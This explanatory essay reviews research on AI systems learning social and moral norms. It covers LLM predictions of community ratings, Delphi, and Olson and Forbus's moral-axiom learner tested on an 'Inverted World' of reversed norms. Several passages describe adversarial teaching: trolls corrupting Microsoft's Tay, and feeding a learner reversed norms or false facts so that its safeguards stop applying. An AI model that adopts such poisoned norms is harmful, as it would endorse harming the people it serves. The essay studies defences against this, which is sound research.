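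The models predicted the ratings well without being given any respondents' statements. GPT-5, from August 2025, was slightly better than the older GPT-4.5 at ranking behaviours but worse at placing them on the scale. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in Americans' average ratings, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5, but were off by an average of 0.81 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 0.68. Some individual errors were much larger. Americans rated reading in class 7.9, which GPT-5 almost matched, but the prediction from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly six points too low.

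The United States is an easy case because people have written so much about life there. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on smaller groups. The researchers collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, including ones for historians' answers, personal finance and Canadian politics, and asked models which comments each community had valued. Half of the comments, the valued ones, had scores in the top 5% for their community, and the other half came from the bottom 70%. The researchers measured success by the chance that a model ranks a valued comment above one of the others, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

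| Model | What it received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The comment | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | Also a description of the community | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | Also the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 (a much smaller model) | Training on the community's comments | 0.65 |
| ModernBERT (a text classifier) | Training on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT | Separate training for each community | 0.74 |

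Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training on the particular community. Their results are stronger evidence for the training than for treating each community separately, since keeping the communities apart raised ModernBERT's score by only 0.01. Most of what the model learned apparently applied to all the communities.

The low scores of the models without training have other possible explanations too. The researchers asked them whether a comment was in the top 5%, which implies that the answer is usually no, but half of the test comments qualified. The models rejected over 80% of the valued comments. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, while the votes are from 2016 and 2017. Finally, votes measure something other than norms, since a dull comment may get few votes without breaking any rule.

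### Adding one more statement

Olson and Forbus object to batch training, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of examples, because it does not let the model keep learning from each new remark.

The objection applies to Delphi. Its training took about 72 hours on specialised hardware, and one new remark by Karli would have little effect among 1.7 million examples. If she later changed her mind, nobody could find the old remark in the weights and delete it. The researchers updated Delphi after its launch by collecting 200,000 answers to visitors' queries and training a new version, Delphi+, which disagreed with the sentences about human rights in 0.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the original. Smaller updates are possible, since 100 examples were enough to adapt Delphi to recognising hate speech, but Karli's remark is only one example.

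Language models that take instructions can avoid this problem. A program can store Karli's remark with her name, the date and the place, and insert it into the text given to the model before it answers. The model can use the remark immediately, without any change to its weights, and the program can remove it just as quickly. The objection therefore applies to a training method, not to language models in general. But the program still has to choose which stored statements to insert, so the problem of the boots in the market arises again.

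Goyal and colleagues found little evidence that inserted statements improve the answers. They showed models three comments from the community, each marked as valued or not, before asking about a new one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.58 to 0.60, and the scores of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini did not change. The batch method, training on the community's data, helped far more on this test.

However, three comments are very little evidence, and none of them may have stated a norm. If a joke about a video game is popular, the community might have liked the joke, the game or the brevity. A long-standing member's statement that "We don't allow jokes here" would be more informative. Goyal and colleagues did not test such statements, so their result doesn't show that a model would ignore them.

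*LoSoNA* (2026) describes a test closer to the visitor's position. A model plays one member of a group chat. It reads a description of the participants and the earlier conversation, then writes the next message. A judge compares that message with a norm of the group that the model has never seen stated. The instructions range from just writing the next message to looking for a repeated local pattern. Because the conversation stays the same across instructions, the test can separate two kinds of failure. A model that follows the norm only when told to look for a pattern can recognise it but doesn't apply it unprompted. If the model fails even with that hint, it has probably not recognised the pattern. A member of the group could state the norm in one sentence, which might help in both cases.

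## The Inverted World: when the community teaches that hitting is right

A learner that has worked out what a community believes still has to decide whether to act on it. Going barefoot because the islanders don't require shoes does no harm, but the same willingness to fit in would be dangerous in a community that approved of assault. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, but had no way to decide whether to act on what it learned. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) recounts that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cancer" and posted that it loved feminism. Microsoft took it down the same day.

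Olson wants a learner that does what the local people think it should do, unless they are wrong. To tell when they are wrong, the learner needs a standard that doesn't come from them.

### Beliefs that are true by luck

The argument for such a standard starts with a story by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Gullible Joe believes whatever his friends tell him. As a joke, they tell him that the moon is made of cheese, and by coincidence it is. Joe's belief is true, but he doesn't know it, because he would have believed his friends even if the moon had been made of rock. A scientist who examined the moon with instruments would know, because the instruments would have revealed any rock.

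Olson applies this to a machine that learns norms only from testimony:

1. Suppose that hitting people really is wrong, and that the machine has adopted this norm because its teachers said so.
2. The teachers could easily have said the opposite. They might have been trolls, or tired, or in a joking mood.
3. The machine would then have adopted the opposite norm, and hitting would still have been wrong.
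4. The machine's belief is therefore true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

The first step assumes moral realism, the view that some norms are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Olson does not defend this assumption, and says that ethics would have little to offer without it. Conventions, by contrast, depend on what the community thinks. If the islanders had sincerely told the visitor that shoes were compulsory, shoes would have been compulsory there. Asking the islanders is therefore the right way to learn their conventions, because the visitor has no further truth to discover.

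Factual beliefs that come from other people also depend on luck. A machine with a camera can check some of them, but it can't see that an act is wrong. Olson argues that one can justify a norm only by a more basic norm, as when someone says that hitting is wrong because harming people is wrong. The justifications have to end somewhere, and Olson ends them with moral axioms.

The argument's strength depends on its second step. Trolls did reach Tay, so any true moral beliefs it picked up were lucky. A child whose parents, neighbours and teachers all say that hitting is wrong is in a different position. Those people could have said the opposite without any change in the laws of nature, but their whole way of life would have had to be different. The argument shows that it is unsafe to learn from just anyone, which is less than Olson concludes. It also casts doubt on ordinary knowledge. Most people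 know where their grandmother went to school only because relatives told them, and they cannot check.

Rating speakers for reliability, as in the island theory, would discount trolls and jokers, but people who sincerely believed hitting was right would still get high ratings.

### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Philosophers have a related debate about moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim because someone else makes it. Alison Hills gives a well-known example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor accepts this. Many people find her behaviour odd, though they would not find it odd if she asked the friend whether animals can suffer.

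According to Hills (2013) in *Moral Testimony*, Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong, give the reasons when told that it is wrong, and do both in similar cases. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills allows that people with poor judgement may do better to follow advice.

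Olson cites Hills in support of the argument from luck, but Hills's complaint is about understanding. Hills accepts that a reliable speaker can pass on moral knowledge. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, compares two remarks about a sales tax. A listener can simply believe an expert who says how much the tax would raise, but should ask why if the expert says that the tax is immoral, however reliable the expert is. *Moral understanding and knowledge* reports that Hills even thinks a person can have moral understanding without knowledge, in a case modelled on one of Pritchard's. So if a machine's teachers were perfectly reliable, its moral beliefs would no longer be right by luck, but it would still lack moral understanding.

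*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with moral deference as such. People ask for moral advice all the time. For example, Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl at school or bullying her, and she has good reason to trust someone who is less attached to them. Sliwa explains Eleanor's case by pointing out that her question is controversial. If Eleanor had asked another equally trustworthy friend, she might have come to believe the opposite. This is close to Olson's argument, but it applies only to questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

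In another of Sliwa's examples, Sam sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit. Sam's ignorance is alarming, but he is right to ask, because almost anyone's judgement is better than his. A machine with no moral sense is in much the same position, which is a good reason to let it learn from people.

The advice to Sam fails in a community where almost everyone is wrong. Sliwa does not consider such a community, but does discuss a doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. Even if the doctor is normally reliable, the patient should weigh this advice against everything else he knows about cyanide. Moral axioms would give a machine something to weigh against bad advice, although in Olson's system they simply override it.

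### Seven axioms

A moral axiom in this system is a norm that the designer enters as true and that testimony can't change. Six of the seven are prohibitions:

- Restricting someone's freedom is impermissible.
- Acting unfairly is impermissible.
- Preventing access to necessary resources is impermissible.
- Harming someone is impermissible.
- Lying is impermissible.
- Breaking an agreement is impermissible.
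- Helping someone is obligatory.

The learner derives more specific norms by combining the axioms with background knowledge. For example, it concludes that kicking a dog is prohibited because harm is prohibited, a dog is an agent (a being that one can harm), and kicking an agent harms it. Olson calls such a conclusion normative knowledge.

The conclusions change with the facts. Drunk driving is impermissible because it is likely to harm people, but that reason would not apply in a video game.

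When the learner has derived a status for an act, it adopts that status, whatever the community believes. Otherwise it adopts the community's view. In the Inverted World, an imaginary community that Olson built by reversing ordinary norms, the rule works like this:

| Act | What the community believes | What the learner derives | What it adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting people | obligatory | impermissible | impermissible |
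| Slurping soup from the bowl | obligatory | nothing | obligatory |
| Helping an injured person | impermissible | nothing | impermissible |

The dissertation's formula for this rule contains a mistake. It lets the learner adopt a status if the learner has derived it, or if the learner has not derived it but some group believes it. The learner therefore adopts both "impermissible" for hitting, which it has derived, and "obligatory", which it has not derived but the community believes. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2022) avoid this contradiction by consulting the community's belief only if the learner has derived no status at all.

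The phrase "some group" is also too broad. A learner that knew two communities with opposite rules about shoes would adopt both, so a designer would have to specify whose conventions apply.

### Teaching the reverse

Olson and Forbus based their experiment on questionnaires from the psychology of moral development. The questionnaires describe moral transgressions, such as a child hitting a brother, and conventional ones, such as a boy entering the girls' bathroom. One question is whether the act would be all right if an authority said so. People tend to change their answers about conventional transgressions but not about moral ones. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people learn to separate morality from convention as their reasoning matures, while Elliot Turiel later argued that even young children can tell them apart.

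The researchers collected 133 descriptions of transgressions from such studies. Of these, 109 were distinct, 34 of them moral and 75 conventional. The researchers wrote down the norm that each one broke. "Bob hit Jill", for example, breaks the norm that you should not hit people. These norms make up the Normal World. In the Inverted World every norm is reversed, so the learner hears that it should hit people, kill people and talk back to teachers.

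The researchers taught the system the norms of one world and asked it about all 109 acts, then did the same for the other world. They ran each test with and without the axioms. In the Inverted World, a correct answer agrees with the teachers on conventional items but contradicts them on moral ones.

| World and items | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal World, all 109 items | 109 | 109 |
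| Inverted World, 34 moral items | 0 | 28 |
| – 27 that depend on a prohibition | 0 | 27 |
| – 7 that depend on the obligation to help | 0 | 1 |
| Inverted World, 75 conventional items | 75 | 74 |

The system also had to give its reasons. For 26 of the 28 moral items it got right, it named the axiom the researchers expected. In one of the other two, it classified coercing someone with a gun as harm rather than as a restriction of freedom, which is reasonable. Its one mistake about a convention was to reject talking back to a teacher, because it had found a link between talking back and harm in its knowledge base.

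The first report lists only five axioms, without the two about lying and breaking agreements, but gives the same scores. Either those two changed no answers or the list was incomplete.

### Why the duty to help gave so little protection

The learner accepted the lesson "you should not help someone that is injured" because the lesson doesn't contradict its axioms. Under those axioms, a prohibition on an act also covers more specific versions of that act, but an obligation doesn't, so a general duty to help creates no duty to help a particular injured person.

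A more general prohibition therefore rules out more acts, while a more general obligation determines what to do in fewer particular cases. Olson and Forbus chose very general axioms, which worked well for the prohibitions but made the duty to help almost useless. They compare this to Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which specify exactly what to do or avoid (such as not making false promises), and imperfect duties, which leave people to judge when and how much to do (such as helping others).

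Olson suggests two remedies. One is to write more specific obligations, such as a duty to help someone who is unconscious. This works for the cases a designer thinks of, but it gives up the advantage of a short list. The other is to have the learner consider what would happen if it did nothing. If leaving an unconscious person in the street would lead to harm, the prohibition on harm would apply. That would cover many more cases, perhaps too many, since someone who buys a coffee could have given the money to a charity that prevents harm.

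A narrower axiom, against leaving someone in serious danger when one could easily help, might work better than either. It would cover every such case without forbidding people to buy coffee.

### What the scores measure

The perfect score in the Normal World shows that the system can store a norm and retrieve it. The researchers gave every statement a reliability of 0.9, so a single statement was enough to pass the threshold, and no teacher contradicted another. The questions used the same behaviours and contexts as the lessons, so a lookup table would also have scored 109 out of 109. Olson presents the result as evidence that the system can learn a population's beliefs from its members' testimony, but the experiment doesn't test the difficult parts, such as handling disagreement and pressure on speakers.

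The lessons of the Normal World also include the rules that women should not work as mechanical engineers and that men should not work as nurses. The system adopted both rules, and the researchers counted this as correct when scoring it. Its axioms against unfairness and against restricting freedom did not stop it from adopting them, apparently because no stored fact connected the axioms to these rules.

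The score of zero on moral items in the Inverted World was just as predictable, because a system without axioms repeats what it has heard, and this one had heard only the reverse of each norm. The Inverted World differs from the human questionnaire, in which people with an ordinary upbringing imagine that an authority allows hitting. Olson's 2022 proposal came closer to the questionnaire because it would have taught a system the normal lessons first and the reversed ones afterwards. Under the island theory, a learner that had heard both versions of each norm equally often would have reached no conclusion about either.

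The 28 correct answers show that derived norms can withstand false testimony. How far this would extend to new cases is unclear, because the researchers tested the system only on acts it had been taught about. Olson also added 120 facts and 20 rules to the knowledge base by hand. One rule states that banishing someone because they are disabled is discriminatory, which looks like it was written for a particular test item. A list of 34 verdicts, one for each moral item, would have got every item right with far fewer entries.

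Axioms are better than such a list only if they also give the right answers about acts that nobody considered when writing the facts and rules. A better test would fix the knowledge base first and then have other people supply the items. It would also provide more evidence about moral understanding in Hills's sense, which includes the ability to deal with similar cases.

Where the original studies disagreed about whether a transgression was moral or conventional, Olson changed the label to fit the axioms. These changes would have made the system look better at separating morality from convention than it was. Neither account of the experiment reports how many labels changed.

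### Who writes the axioms

One objection is that the axioms are also testimony, since a programmer typed them in and could have typed something else. Olson's 2022 paper compares this to the theory that acts are right because God commands them, with the programmer in the role of God.

Olson replies that a few very general principles depend less on any one society than thousands of specific judgements do. Programmers should choose these principles as if behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in the society that would live by them. Olson claims to have "parried" the objection but is not sure of having defeated it.

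The reply has some force, because trolls can easily send a chatbot thousands of bad examples, whereas a team that reviews seven sentences is unlikely to accidentally approve of harming people. But this supports choosing teachers carefully as much as it supports using axioms. A learner that took its norms only from people chosen with equal care would also be hard to corrupt.

General principles are also easy to agree on because they leave so much open. Almost everyone thinks unfairness is wrong, including many people who would keep women out of engineering. How the learner treats a rule that excludes women from engineering depends on the facts and rules connecting it to unfairness, which the programmer also supplies.

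The Inverted World changed only the norms, not the facts. An adversary who could also teach facts might tell the learner that hitting people doesn't hurt them, and the axiom against harm would then no longer apply to hitting. Olson answers that a machine could check facts with its senses. A camera might work for hitting, since it can show someone in pain, but it can't show that a hiring rule is unfair.

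### Surgery

Surgeons harm people by cutting them, so the learner would classify surgery as impermissible, even if the patient had agreed to it.

Olson and Forbus reply that a surgeon's duty to cure a patient often entails a duty to cut. The learner would then derive that harm is both obligatory and impermissible, and this contradiction would usefully reveal a moral dilemma. A person could resolve the dilemma, or a program could compare the amounts of harm. In the longer run, people could remove the cause of the dilemma, as they partly did by inventing anaesthesia.

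This reply does not fit the seven axioms. Their only obligation is to help, and a general duty to help does not imply a duty to operate on this patient, just as it did not imply a duty to help an injured person. The learner would derive only that surgery is impermissible, so no contradiction would alert anyone, and it would override the community's belief that surgery is allowed. For the same reason, it would forbid a lie that saved someone's life, and it might forbid parents to send a child to bed, since that restricts the child's freedom.

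The experiment could not reveal this problem because every item was a transgression of some kind. The 74 correct answers about conventions show that the axioms left most of those rules unaffected, but not that the same would be true of surgery.

In the dissertation, Olson also suggests that the system could give reasons for and against an act and leave the final judgement to a person. This is more promising, though the axioms could then no longer override the community automatically. The learner could instead report each case where its conclusion contradicts what the community believes. A sensible person would side with the learner about hitting and with the community about surgery, but in the Inverted World that person would have to come from outside the community, because its members are taught that hitting is right.

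### Where morality ends and convention begins

The design also assumes that one can separate morality from convention. The Delphi paper questions this, citing psychologists who found no coherent boundary between the two. Olson and Forbus discuss an example from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, about Brahmans who consider it morally wrong to eat chicken after a funeral because they believe it harms a soul in the afterlife.

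Olson and Forbus answer that a norm is moral if it follows from principles that hold regardless of people's practices, and conventional if it depends on those practices. People can be mistaken about which kind a norm is. On this view, the rule about chicken may be a convention, but the Brahmans are wrong to call it a moral prohibition.

The distinction is clear in principle, but applying it depends heavily on the facts. Like the learner, the Brahmans start from the wrongness of harm and add a belief about what causes it. If someone told the learner that eating chicken after a funeral harms a soul, it would derive the same prohibition. Its designers agree with the Brahmans that harm is wrong but disagree with them about the afterlife.

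Conventions can also determine what is harmful. Olson mentions the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which is arbitrary but matters morally because people rely on it. The same can be true of manners. One lesson in the Inverted World is in favour of insulting people, and the system represents an insult as an act that makes someone feel offended. If causing offence is a kind of harm, then a guest in the Inverted World who eats soup with a spoon, which we consider polite, may harm the host by offending them. To apply its axiom against harm, a learner would first have to find out what local people consider insulting.
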